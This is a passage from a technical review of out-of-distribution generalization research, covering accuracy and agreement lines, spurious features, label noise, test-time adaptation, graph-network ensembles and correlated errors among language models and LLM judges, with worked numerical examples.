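Seeds can't explain all of the variation, because the OOD accuracies remained highly variable even when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs. Averaging ten independent runs should cut the spread due to seeds by a factor of about three. Starting from ImageNet-pretrained weights did not strengthen the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Strong data augmentation helped most, greatly reducing the OOD variation but not eliminating it.

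The researchers also considered whether the test set contributed to the variation. Patches from one slide or hospital resemble each other, so thousands of them may carry little more information than a handful of independent ones. To test this, they built artificial CIFAR-10 datasets from altered copies of a few photographs. Repetition in the test set increased the OOD variation much more than repetition in the training set did.

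Repetition alone could explain the whole 45-point range only if the new hospital's patches were equivalent to about 15 independent ones. If networks with a true accuracy of 75% are tested on n independent patches, their scores have a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25/n). For nearly all the scores to fill a 45-point range, the standard deviation must be about 11 points, so n must be about 15.

### Two rules that fit the training data equally well

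A spurious feature can produce the same scatter. Suppose that a rule based on the shape of the cells and a rule based on the darkness of the stain are each right on 95% of ID patches. At the new hospital, the shape rule is still right on 95%, but the stain rule drops to 50%. A network that applies the shape rule to a random share λ of patches and the stain rule to the rest has

ID accuracy = 95%

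OOD accuracy = 50% + λ × 45%.

ID accuracy doesn't depend on λ, so on the accuracy plot these networks form a vertical column from 50% to 95% OOD accuracy. The training labels don't determine λ, so something else must. If the seed alone did, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, OOD accuracies would have a standard deviation of 13 points, which would fall to 4 for averages over ten runs. Since the measured accuracies still varied greatly after averaging, the architecture and training settings probably also affect which rule a network relies on more.

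This would explain why augmentation helps, if the altered copies differ in color or contrast. The stain rule would then fit the training data less well than the shape rule, so training would favor the shape rule. But nobody has shown that the poor networks learned the stain rule, and repeated patches remain another possible explanation.

Real networks don't have to switch between rules. They can add up evidence from several features, and then a spurious feature can tilt the accuracy line as well as scatter the points around it. Suppose that each input consists of two numbers. Both equal 1.2 times the label (1 or −1) plus independent normal noise with a variance of 1. After the shift, the first number is unchanged, but the 1.2 in the second becomes 1.2k. At k = 0 the second number has become useless, and at k = −1 it points to the wrong label. A classifier weights the two numbers by cos t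 and sin t and predicts the sign of the sum. Because the squared weights add up to 1, the noise in the sum also has a variance of 1, and

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = 1.2 (cos t + sin t)

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = 1.2 (cos t + k sin t).

| Weight on stable feature | Weight on spurious feature | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, feature useless | OOD accuracy, feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
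| 0.92 | 0.38 | 94.2% | 86.6% | 74.2% |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 95.5% | 80.2% | 50.0% |
| 0.38 | 0.92 | 94.2% | 67.7% | 25.8% |
| 0 | 1 | 88.5% | 50.0% | 11.5% |

The two classifiers with 94.2% ID accuracy differ in OOD accuracy by 19 points if the spurious feature becomes useless and by 48 if it reverses. The trend also depends on which classifiers we plot, since OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises in the top three rows but rises with it in the bottom three.

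On probit axes, the five points lie on part of an ellipse, which is one way to produce the curved relations that *Accuracy on the Curve* found in datasets with spurious features. The table's ID column corresponds to a subgroup in which the spurious feature still predicts the label, and the last column corresponds to a subgroup in which it is misleading.

### When the more accurate network does worse

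Before 2022, researchers knew of negative trends mostly from constructed worst cases. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reported them on several real datasets. In these cases, as ID accuracy improves, OOD accuracy rises more slowly and eventually falls, so reaching the best OOD accuracy requires giving up some ID accuracy.

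They also explain why earlier studies could have missed this. Researchers commonly select models by ID accuracy, even when studying OOD performance. In the table above, selecting by ID accuracy would keep the classifier with equal weights, which has 95.5% ID accuracy, and discard the one that ignores the spurious feature and does best under either shift. Researchers who select models this way can't find the best OOD models when the trend is negative, and their plots will contain few points that could reveal the trend.

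Inverse trends can occur on real data, and Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) investigated their cause in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by producing them deliberately. They used handwritten digits from MNIST, labeled by whether the digit was below five. They corrupted a share of the labels and colored the digits so that color partly predicted the label. Then they trained small three-layer networks until they fit every training label, including the corrupted ones. The OOD digits had clean labels and a weaker link between color and label. With little label noise, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy, but with more noise it fell as ID accuracy rose.

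The second experiment used satellite photographs in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. The researchers fine-tuned more than 400 ImageNet-pretrained networks of five architectures, with various widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay. In the noisy version, each training label had a 50% chance of being corrupted.

| Training labels | Do the networks fit every training label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
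|---|---|---|
| Clean | yes | positive |
| Noisy | yes | negative |
| Noisy | no, because of early stopping, stronger regularization or narrower networks | positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The spurious link between region and label was present in all three rows, so the link alone isn't enough to reverse the trend. Sanyal and colleagues also report evidence that the trend doesn't reverse without the link. In these experiments, the trend reversed only when the data had a spurious feature and noisy labels, and the network fit the noise.

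Their explanation is that a network can fit a mislabeled example only by using details that distinguish it from the others. This leaves the network with small weights on many features unrelated to the task. On ID data, the effects of these weights largely cancel, but a shift can push many of the features in a harmful direction at once.

They prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose that a classifier uses n irrelevant features, each with a weight between τ and M in size. The shift adds independent random amounts to these features, with spread σ, and on average it pushes the classifier's score the wrong way by at least γ per unit of weight. If no input has a score above C, and C is at most nτγ, then the shift flips the label of a positively classified input with probability at least

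1 − exp(−n (τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)).

With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the bound gives:

| Irrelevant features used | Probability of a flipped label, at least |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 60 | 57% |
| 100 | 99% |

The theorem does not show any harm from 40 features, but it shows severe harm from 100. This is also why more data may not help. If 1% of labels are wrong, a network has to memorize 10 mistakes in a dataset of 1,000 examples and 1,000 mistakes in one of 100,000. In a linear simulation, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy, but with label noise they lowered OOD accuracy. By contrast, Miller and colleagues had found that more training data moves a network up the ordinary line on CIFAR-10.

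These experiments show that the reversal can happen, but not that it is common. The theorem assumes a shift that pushes against the classifier's weights, much like the adversarial shifts that break the line in the Gaussian model, and a 50% chance of corruption is far more noise than most curated datasets contain. Still, anyone who trains on cheap web labels can apply the result by stopping before the network has memorized all of them.

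### Does a benchmark with a straight line test robustness?

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that if spurious features can scatter or reverse the trend, a benchmark on which accuracy follows a rising line may not be testing for them. Domain generalization is the attempt to train models that keep working on data from new sources. Researchers in the field had noticed that ordinary training often beats methods designed for this purpose. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that the OOD test sets lack the shifts that would expose the harm from spurious features, not that these features do little harm in practice.

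Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example of what such a test set would miss. In a collection of chest X-rays, many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube will do well on these X-rays and on those from any other hospital where patients have already been treated, but it will fail on new patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

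Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the OOD test. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features and show that the accuracy line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), explains that a shift reveals this reliance only if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes much weaker relative to the noise.

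For the two-feature classifiers, the spurious feature must lose more than half its strength before using it lowers OOD accuracy. The classifier that weights both features equally has lower OOD accuracy than the stable-feature classifier only if (1 + k)/√2 is less than 1, where k is the fraction of its strength that the spurious feature keeps. This means k must be below about 0.41. If k is 0.7, the classifier that uses both features has 92.5% OOD accuracy and the one that ignores the spurious feature has 88.5%. A benchmark with this shift would give higher scores to classifiers that use the spurious feature, and higher ID accuracy would go with higher OOD accuracy.

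The researchers found that most of the widely used datasets they checked from DomainBed and WILDS, two collections of domain generalization benchmarks, still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend prioritizing the few that don't, and looking for new test data in natural events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic.

The argument is sound but limited. A straight line can appear even when the training data contain spurious features, contrary to what Stanford HAI's account suggests. With k = 0.7, the feature has weakened but the models still gain from it. Other kinds of shift can also break the line. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 photographs does so, and a change in covariance explains this better than spurious features do. A researcher who chose benchmarks only for their weak correlations would therefore include some that are noisy but don't test for spurious features.

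A benchmark can also be useful without testing for spurious features. If a hospital wants to know how a network will perform on next year's patients, and those patients resemble this year's, a rising line is helpful because it suggests that networks that are more accurate on this year's patients will also be more accurate on next year's.

### Negative trends inside a positive average

OOD accuracy can rise with ID accuracy across a whole test set even if models with higher ID accuracy do worse on many of its inputs. Suppose one network has 90% ID accuracy and another has 80%, and the OOD test set has 700 ordinary photographs of animals and 300 of partly hidden animals.

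| | Ordinary photographs | Partly hidden animals | All OOD photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 90% ID accuracy | 630 of 700 (90%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |
| Network with 80% ID accuracy | 525 of 700 (75%) | 165 of 300 (55%) | 690 of 1,000 (69%) |

The better network is six points more accurate overall but 15 points less accurate on the hidden animals. The last column alone doesn't show this deficit.

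Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing benchmarks for such groups. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the ID data, with varied architectures, pretraining and settings, and record which OOD examples each one gets right.
2. Fix a number S of OOD examples to select, and give every example a selection weight between 0 and 1.
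3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between the models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps the total weight near S.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

The table shows the largest selection on which the correlation was still below −0.3, the researchers' threshold for a negative trend.

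| Dataset | Models | OOD examples | Largest selection with a negative trend | Share of OOD examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments about various groups | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, objects from a new photograph collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
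| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, animals at a new camera trap | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays but −0.60 on the 55,000 selected X-rays. On Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 for all photographs and −0.77 for a selection of up to 1,000.

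Three quarters of a test set can have a negative trend while the whole has a strongly positive one, because a correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how far they move. If a more accurate model loses 3 points on 77% of the X-rays and gains 20 on the other 23%, it gains about 2 points overall. The −0.60 therefore doesn't measure how many patients in the selected group would be worse off with a more accurate model.

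The researchers also use a much looser standard for a line than the earlier studies did. They count any correlation above 0.3, or an R² above 0.09, as accuracy on the line, while Baek and colleagues required an R² of 0.95 for a strong line. The Camelyon17 fit that Baek and colleagues reported, with an R² of 0.26 and so a correlation of about 0.5, would meet the looser standard.

One concern is that a search over so many subsets will always find one with a negative trend, but the controls address much of this concern. Random selections of the same size kept the strong positive correlation, and the results on held-out models show that the selection isn't tailored to particular networks. On the chest X-rays, the trend weakened but remained negative when the held-out models came from entirely different architecture families. Choosing the examples least similar to the training data, as measured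 by CLIP, did not produce a negative trend. On PACS, the ten least similar sketches still gave a correlation of 0.52.

Mislabeled test examples are harder to rule out. In a task with two labels, a network that correctly reads a mislabeled X-ray is marked wrong, so accuracy on such X-rays falls as networks improve, including held-out networks. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the examples models most often get wrong have a correlation near zero, so OODSelect isn't just finding hard or mislabeled ones. This only partly answers the objection, because when nearly every model fails on an example, there is little variation to correlate with anything.

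A better answer comes from vision-language models, which the researchers tested without training them on the ID data. These models' ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples rose together, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 0.94 on the chest X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17. If wrong labels caused the negative trend, they should have caused it in these models too. The contrast suggests that the trend comes from something models learn from the ID data. It doesn't show that vision-language models are robust, since the two test sets are equally unfamiliar to them, or equally familiar if their training included the public datasets.

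The selected groups are only partly interpretable. On Terra Incognita, they include bobcats behind obstacles and in infrared photographs, while the photographs left out show bobcats centered in the frame in daylight. Among the selected chest X-rays, 68% had a finding in the category "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of all OOD X-rays. The mix of patients by sex and race also differed, as did the share with medical devices. These differences are statistically significant but modest, so none defines the group. Descriptions written by language models were inconsistent.

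Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the positive line is "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples, but in their NeurIPS abstract they wrote only that it "can be". The weaker wording suits the evidence better, because on PACS the trend was already neutral for a selection of 60% of the sketches, and the group with a negative trend was tiny.

The two 2025 papers, which share a first author, also seem to conflict. One argues that standard benchmarks mostly lack the shifts that expose spurious features, and the other finds such shifts inside the same benchmarks. Both can be right if a harmful shift affects only some of the test examples and the average over all of them hides it. In that case researchers can build a better test from data they already have, as Salaudeen and colleagues propose.

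### Adapting networks to the shifted data

Changing the networks instead of the test set can sometimes restore a missing line. In test-time adaptation, a network adjusts itself to unlabeled OOD inputs before it labels them, for example by recomputing the averages it uses to normalize its internal signals. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) tested seven such methods on nine shifts with more than 40 architectures. The methods improved OOD accuracy. They also strengthened both the accuracy and agreement lines, most of all on shifts where neither line had been clear before adaptation.

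A simple case shows how this could work. Suppose that a new stain makes every patch darker and changes nothing else. If darkness hardly varied in training, a network's response to it had no effect on ID accuracy, so training left that response free. At the new hospital, it moves all of the network's scores in the same direction by some amount b, measured in standard deviations of the score. For a linear classifier with 95% ID accuracy and equally common labels,

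OOD accuracy = ½ [Φ(1.645 + b) + Φ(1.645 − b)].

| Response to the darker stain, b | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 4 | 50% |

This covers the whole range that Miller and colleagues measured on Camelyon17, and it doesn't require a feature that predicted the label in training. Subtracting the average of the new hospital's patches removes b from every network's scores and returns all the networks to 95% accuracy, so the points that formed a column on the plot merge into one.

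The correction can lower accuracy when the mix of labels changes. If 90% of the new patches contained tumor, subtracting the average would also remove part of the signal for tumor. The accuracy of a network with b = 0, which needed no correction, would drop from 95% to about 67%.

Adaptation makes ALine usable on more shifts by restoring the clear agreement line that the method needs. But the adapted networks behave alike partly because they have all adjusted to the same OOD inputs, so the restored lines don't show that the training data alone had fixed their behavior.

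### Freedom that ID accuracy leaves open

Some of the scatter around an accuracy line is sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows. The rest is variation in OOD accuracy among networks with the same ID accuracy. This variation is very little on CIFAR-10.1 but may be tens of percentage points on Camelyon17.

Networks whose OOD accuracies differ this much must also disagree on many OOD patches. Two networks with 95% ID accuracy can disagree on at most 10% of ID patches. If one has 95% OOD accuracy and the other 50%, they must disagree on between 45% and 55% of OOD patches. Comparing their predictions at the new hospital would reveal this disagreement without labels, but wouldn't show which network is more accurate.

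Small scatter is weaker evidence, because networks that all learned the same spurious feature also sit close together on the plot, far below where a better rule would put them. The negative trends that Sanyal and colleagues produced are a similar case, because ID accuracy helps to predict OOD accuracy there, but networks with higher ID accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy.

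## When networks agree because they share their mistakes

Networks trained separately on the same data sometimes all give the same wrong answer, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, looked for such cases in CIFAR-10 and its shifted versions. They gave each photograph a confusion score, which is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged probabilities, averaged over training. Most low-scoring photographs were easy, but a few showed planes on the sea. In the training photographs the sea appears mostly with ships, so every network can learn the same spurious feature and confidently give the same wrong label.

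Other spurious features make the networks disagree. A white background appears with cars, ships, birds and deer, so it points to several classes at once and gives a high confusion score. Şimşek and colleagues found that most of the accuracy lost on the shifted test sets came from photographs with high scores, where the ensemble is uncertain. Unanimous mistakes caused less of the loss. Wrong labels also produce low-score mistakes, because the networks agree on an answer that the label contradicts.

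When networks make the same mistakes, the agreement line moves toward the diagonal, where OOD agreement equals ID agreement. Suppose two networks each label 90% of ID inputs correctly and agree on 90%. A shift then makes both wrong on another 20% of inputs that both had labeled correctly. Each network's accuracy falls to 70%, but their agreement depends on whether they give the same wrong labels.

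| New mistakes on which both give the same wrong label | OOD accuracy | OOD agreement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70% | 70% |
| half | 70% | 80% |
| all | 70% | 90% |

If the agreement line passes through this pair's point, the last column is ALine-S's estimate for a network with 90% ID accuracy. The estimate is 10 points too high in the second row and 20 points too high in the third. Checking R² doesn't reveal the error, because many such pairs can form a perfectly straight line near the diagonal. Pairs with a high similarity score ρ in the Gaussian model cause the same problem.

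### Fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model

Copies of a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data) all start from the same weights, and fine-tuning usually moves them only a short distance. They might therefore keep the pretrained model's mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested whether agreement still matches accuracy in this setting. The researchers varied one thing at a time:

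- *Random heads.* The head is the last layer, which turns the model's features into answers. Each copy's head starts from different random weights.
- *Data order.* Each copy sees the same training examples in a different order.
- *Data subsets.* Each copy trains on its own random 10% of the examples.

They also stopped copies at different points in training to get a range of accuracies. For images, they trained linear heads on CLIP's frozen features. For text, they fine-tuned all the weights of GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, two language models small by current standards.

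In the CLIP experiments, agreement followed a strong linear trend with all three sources of randomness, but only random heads gave a line that matched the accuracy line. With the other two, the agreement line was steeper and close to the diagonal. The language models showed the same pattern less strongly. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 10% on a true accuracy of 60% is 6 percentage points.

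| What differs between copies | CIFAR-10 corruptions | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.64% | 6.34% | 3.48% | 11.70% |
| Data order | 37.01% | 10.30% | 9.59% | 15.40% |
| Data subsets | 35.85% | 16.21% | 13.94% | 15.50% |

Random heads were best on every shift here, though their average error of 15% on the corrupted photographs is still large. Their advantage varied in further experiments. When the researchers fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights, the errors were 29% with random heads, 34% with data subsets and 70% with data order. When they trained only linear heads on GPT2-Medium for SNLI, data subsets did slightly better than random heads (5.3% versus 5.9%).

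The source of randomness hardly mattered in two settings. ResNet18 networks trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through CIFAR-10 gave matching lines with all three sources, as did GPT2 models that wrote out their answers as text. The GPT2 models have no separate head, so the researchers instead randomized the starting values of the small weight matrices added for fine-tuning. The head therefore seems to play a special role only in lightly trained models that choose among fixed options or passages of text.

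### Why the head matters more than the data order

The 2024 study offers no theory for this result, but the two-weight model from the first section suggests one. In that model, training leaves the difference between the two weights at its starting value, even if we reorder the examples or leave some out. Runs that start from the same weights and fit the data therefore give identical outputs on a new input, while runs that start from different weights may not.

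A linear head on frozen features works in much the same way. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training examples' features to the head's weights. If the training features never vary in some direction, training can't change how the head responds to it, apart from any weight decay. If noise in the shifted photographs then moves the features in that direction, copies that started from the same head all respond alike and tend to make the same mistakes, while copies that started from different random heads respond differently. Real features usually vary a little in every direction, but short training still leaves much of the starting response in place.

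This explains the extra disagreement, but not why random heads would lower agreement by just enough to match accuracy. A match also requires the conditions in the 2025 Gaussian theory.

In the experiment, copies that started with the same head agreed on many shifted inputs where copies with different heads disagreed, although all were trained on the same data. The data therefore did not determine those answers, and much of the agreement came from the shared starting head.

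### Models with different pretraining

The same researchers also fine-tuned eleven language models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, pretrained on different mixtures of text. Agreement-on-the-line could have failed here in two ways. Models with different pretraining could have followed different accuracy lines, as image models often do. Or pairs pretrained on similar text could have agreed more than other pairs, which would have scattered the agreement points.

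On question answering and text classification, all the models followed one accuracy line, and the agreement line closely matched it. The researchers suspect that the pretraining texts were more alike than the image collections used to train different vision models. Fine-tuning on the same data could also have put the models on the same line, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

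With varied heads and base models, ALine-D's average error was 3.6% on both the Amazon and the Reddit questions. ATC's error was 24% on Amazon and 19% on Reddit, and treating raw agreement as accuracy gave an error of about 26% on both. On ImageNet-V2, where all the models were CLIP with different heads, ATC did better than ALine-D (3.0% versus 8.4%).

Accuracy hardly fell on questions about *New York Times* articles or newer Wikipedia passages, so the accuracy line was near the diagonal. Even networks that shared all their mistakes would have given good estimates on these shifts. The Amazon and Reddit results are better evidence because accuracy fell further.

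Agreement-on-the-line didn't hold for models without fine-tuning. When checkpoints of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter language model, were tested zero-shot on the question-answering task, neither their scores nor their agreement followed a clear line.

### Graph networks that learn nearly the same function

Networks can become alike even when they start from different weights. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained ensembles of five graph neural networks, each starting from its own random weights. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In these networks, each node repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbors.

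Ensembles of image classifiers typically assign about 20% more likelihood to the correct labels than single networks do. Vieira and colleagues found a gain of less than 1% on graph classification tasks. They call the cause *epistemic collapse*, meaning that the members' predictions are too similar for their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Averaging the members' weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member, which suggests that the members' weights differed even though their predictions were similar.

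Their direct measurement of disagreement is less decisive. On classification tasks, the disagreement term rarely exceeded a tenth of log C, the maximum entropy for C classes. But the CIFAR-10 ensemble measured by Zamyatin and colleagues reached only about 2% of that maximum on familiar photographs and 12% on house numbers, and low disagreement on familiar data is normal for an accurate ensemble. A more worrying result is that the ensemble's gain in likelihood stayed below 3% on two graph datasets with shifted test nodes, even though errors grew there.

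A road network gave the clearest failure. The task was to predict traffic speeds at places without sensors and to state how uncertain each prediction was. The researchers scored the results by average negative log-likelihood, on which lower is better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process on the road graph | 0.98 |
| Graph network with a spread of weights around one solution | 1.32 |
| The same prediction and uncertainty everywhere | 1.37 |
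| Ensemble of five graph networks | 2.39 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than a constant guess, but it scored worse than that guess because its uncertainty estimates were too low. Those estimates were low even far from any sensor, where the Gaussian process correctly gave higher uncertainty.

Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to the way these networks smooth their outputs across links. Let the *energy* of a set of predictions be the sum, over all links, of the squared difference between the two ends. If every member fits the labeled nodes exactly and the average energy is at most R, then

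total variance between members ≤ (R − E_min) / λ.

Here E_min is the lowest energy among predictions that fit the labels. The number λ measures how well the graph connects unlabeled nodes to labeled ones, and it is small when some unlabeled nodes are poorly connected.

Take three nodes in a row, with the ends labeled 0 and 1 and the middle unlabeled. If a member predicts z for the middle node, its energy is

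z² + (1 − z)² = ½ + 2(z − ½)².

The minimum is ½, at z = ½, and λ is 2. With R = 0.52, the variance between members is at most (0.52 − 0.5)/2 = 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1. This calculation doesn't use the true value of the middle node. If that value is 5, the members still agree on values near ½ and are all badly wrong.

The researchers illustrated the effect with 100 nodes linked in a row, only a few of them labeled. Ordinary networks that did not use the links fitted the labels perfectly but disagreed freely on the unlabeled nodes in between. The graph networks' predictions differed more smoothly, and those of the deeper graph network barely differed. All the networks had the same labels, so the differences in how much they disagreed come from the architecture.

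The theorem doesn't guarantee that trained graph networks have low energy. It also can't explain the second row of the table, where a network with the same smoothing gave much better uncertainty estimates by spreading its weights around one solution. Five separate runs may land on nearly the same function and miss others that the smoothing allows.

### Several heads on one frozen network

A result on satellite images seems to contradict the success of random heads. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) attached five small heads to a frozen spiking network, whose units exchange brief pulses instead of continuous values. They gave each head its own random starting weights and trained the heads with the usual classification loss. The researchers argue that such heads can still end up making much the same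 predictions, because they all receive the same features, labels and loss.

Their main evidence is how well the heads detect unfamiliar images, which is only an indirect measure of how much they disagree. For one architecture, when the researchers scored images by the disagreement term, three frozen networks with five ordinary heads each had an AUROC of 93.3% on aerial photographs of other scenes, compared with 95.2% for five fully separate networks. When they scored images by confidence, the shared heads did slightly better, with 95.1% versus 94.8%. The extra heads still helped, since three networks with a single head each reached only 94.1% by confidence.

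Heads trained to disagree on blurred photographs reached 96.0% by the disagreement term, so the frozen features allowed more useful disagreement than ordinary training had produced.

The two studies are compatible because they compare random heads with different alternatives. In the 2024 experiments, random heads disagreed more than copies that shared a head and differed only in data order. Anumasa and colleagues compare random heads with separate networks and with heads trained to disagree. Random heads could easily disagree more than the copies but less than either of these alternatives.

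The amount of training may also matter. The 2024 researchers deliberately included heads at many stages of training, and a partly trained head retains more of its random initialization. The satellite heads classified about 98% of familiar images correctly, and heads that fit the same features this well have less room to differ. One could test this explanation by training a set of randomly initialized heads on one frozen network and measuring their agreement on shifted inputs at each stage.

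ALine works if the average agreement rate falls by the right amount, even if the networks disagree on the wrong inputs, whereas a detector works only if they disagree on the unfamiliar ones.

If a frozen feature extractor gives a plane on water the same features as a ship, every randomly initialized head that learns to recognize the ship will also label the plane "ship". Retraining the heads would not expose the mistake, because they would still agree. Only a network with different features could recognize the ship and label the plane differently.

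### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether large language models, which differ in architecture, training data and developer, also differ in their mistakes. The study used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

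| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Rate if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 0.423 | 0.127 |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 0.600 | 0.333 |

The random rate is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options, while those on Helm have four. Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the random rate. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

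They then fitted a regression to find which pairs of models share the most wrong answers. On HuggingFace, having the same developer added 0.066 to the rate and having the same base architecture added 0.076. Accuracy mattered too, especially on Helm. The regression predicts a rate of 0.60 for two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies, and 0.74 if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

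Shared wrong answers cause the same error in language models as in ALine. Developers sometimes use one model to judge another, counting an answer as right if it matches the judge's. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and the other model on 60%, with both right on 55% and both wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong option on a third of the questions they both miss, the judged accuracy is 55% + 5% = 60%, which matches the model's true accuracy. If they do so on 60% of those questions, the Helm rate, the judged accuracy is 55% + 9% = 64%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company.

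Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that takes accuracy into account. Let c be the probability that two models choose the same option if each draws its answer from its own output probabilities. Let c₀ be the value expected from independent models, given the average probabilities p and p′ that they assign to the correct answer. With k options per question,

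c₀ = pp′ + (1 − p)(1 − p′)/(k − 1)

similarity = (c − c₀)/(1 − c₀).

A similarity of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would have, and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy on two sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. The trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions.

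The measure treats all questions as equally hard, so models can score as similar even if they have no particular mistakes in common. Suppose two models always answer half of the four-option questions correctly and have a 60% chance on each of the others, independently. They average 80% accuracy and agree on 70.7% of questions, while the formula gives an expected agreement of 65.3%, so their similarity is 0.15. Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why similarity rises with accuracy. Difficulty could still account for part of the overall level of similarity.

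### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the answer key could also make similarity rise with accuracy. When the key is wrong, two models that both choose the correct option are counted as sharing a mistake. More accurate models do this more often and make fewer real mistakes, so these false shared mistakes make up a larger share of their counted errors.

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 50 of 1,000 four-option questions. Two models answer every question independently, with the same chance of choosing the truly correct option and equal chances of choosing each of the others, so the only tendency they share is to choose the correct option.

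| True accuracy | Questions that both miss, according to the key | Same "wrong" answer on those questions | Similarity by the 2025 measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 37% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 82 | 55% | 0.13 |
| 95% | 51 | 91% | 0.47 |

These numbers are hypothetical and don't show that bad keys cause the trends on the real leaderboards. The effect is small for weak models, and a few bad keys can't easily explain why Kim's rate of 0.423 on HuggingFace is so far above 0.127. But as models approach the highest score a key allows, the rate at which they share "wrong" answers becomes a worse measure of shared mistakes.

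Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. If a question has two defensible readings, models may converge on the one that the answer key's author didn't intend. A common arithmetic slip may also lead to one wrong option far more often than to the others. In that case, assuming that models pick wrong options at random sets too low a baseline for their agreement, even if they make their slips independently.

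### Predicting which models fail together

A September 2026 study corrects for tempting options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models the questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. If the two models' error rates are p and p′, they compare this share with

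pp′ / (p + p′ − pp′) × h.

If their errors are independent, the fraction is the chance that both are wrong given that at least one is. The factor h is how often the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same question match. If p = p′ = 0.3 and h = 0.5, the expected share is 0.176 × 0.5, or about 9%. If models picked among the wrong options uniformly at random, h would be ⅓ and the expected share 6%.

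This baseline removes some shared mistakes that one might want to measure. If all 38 models learned the same falsehood from the web, their answers would raise h, and the formula would count the shared mistake as chance. The measure is therefore better at finding unusually similar pairs than mistakes that all models share. Even with the baseline, it counts two models as alike if they fail on the same hard questions.

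Tieman and Markou wanted to predict these shared failures without using benchmark answers. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much one model's text helps a compression program to shorten another's. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between x and y is

[C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / [larger of C(x) and C(y)].

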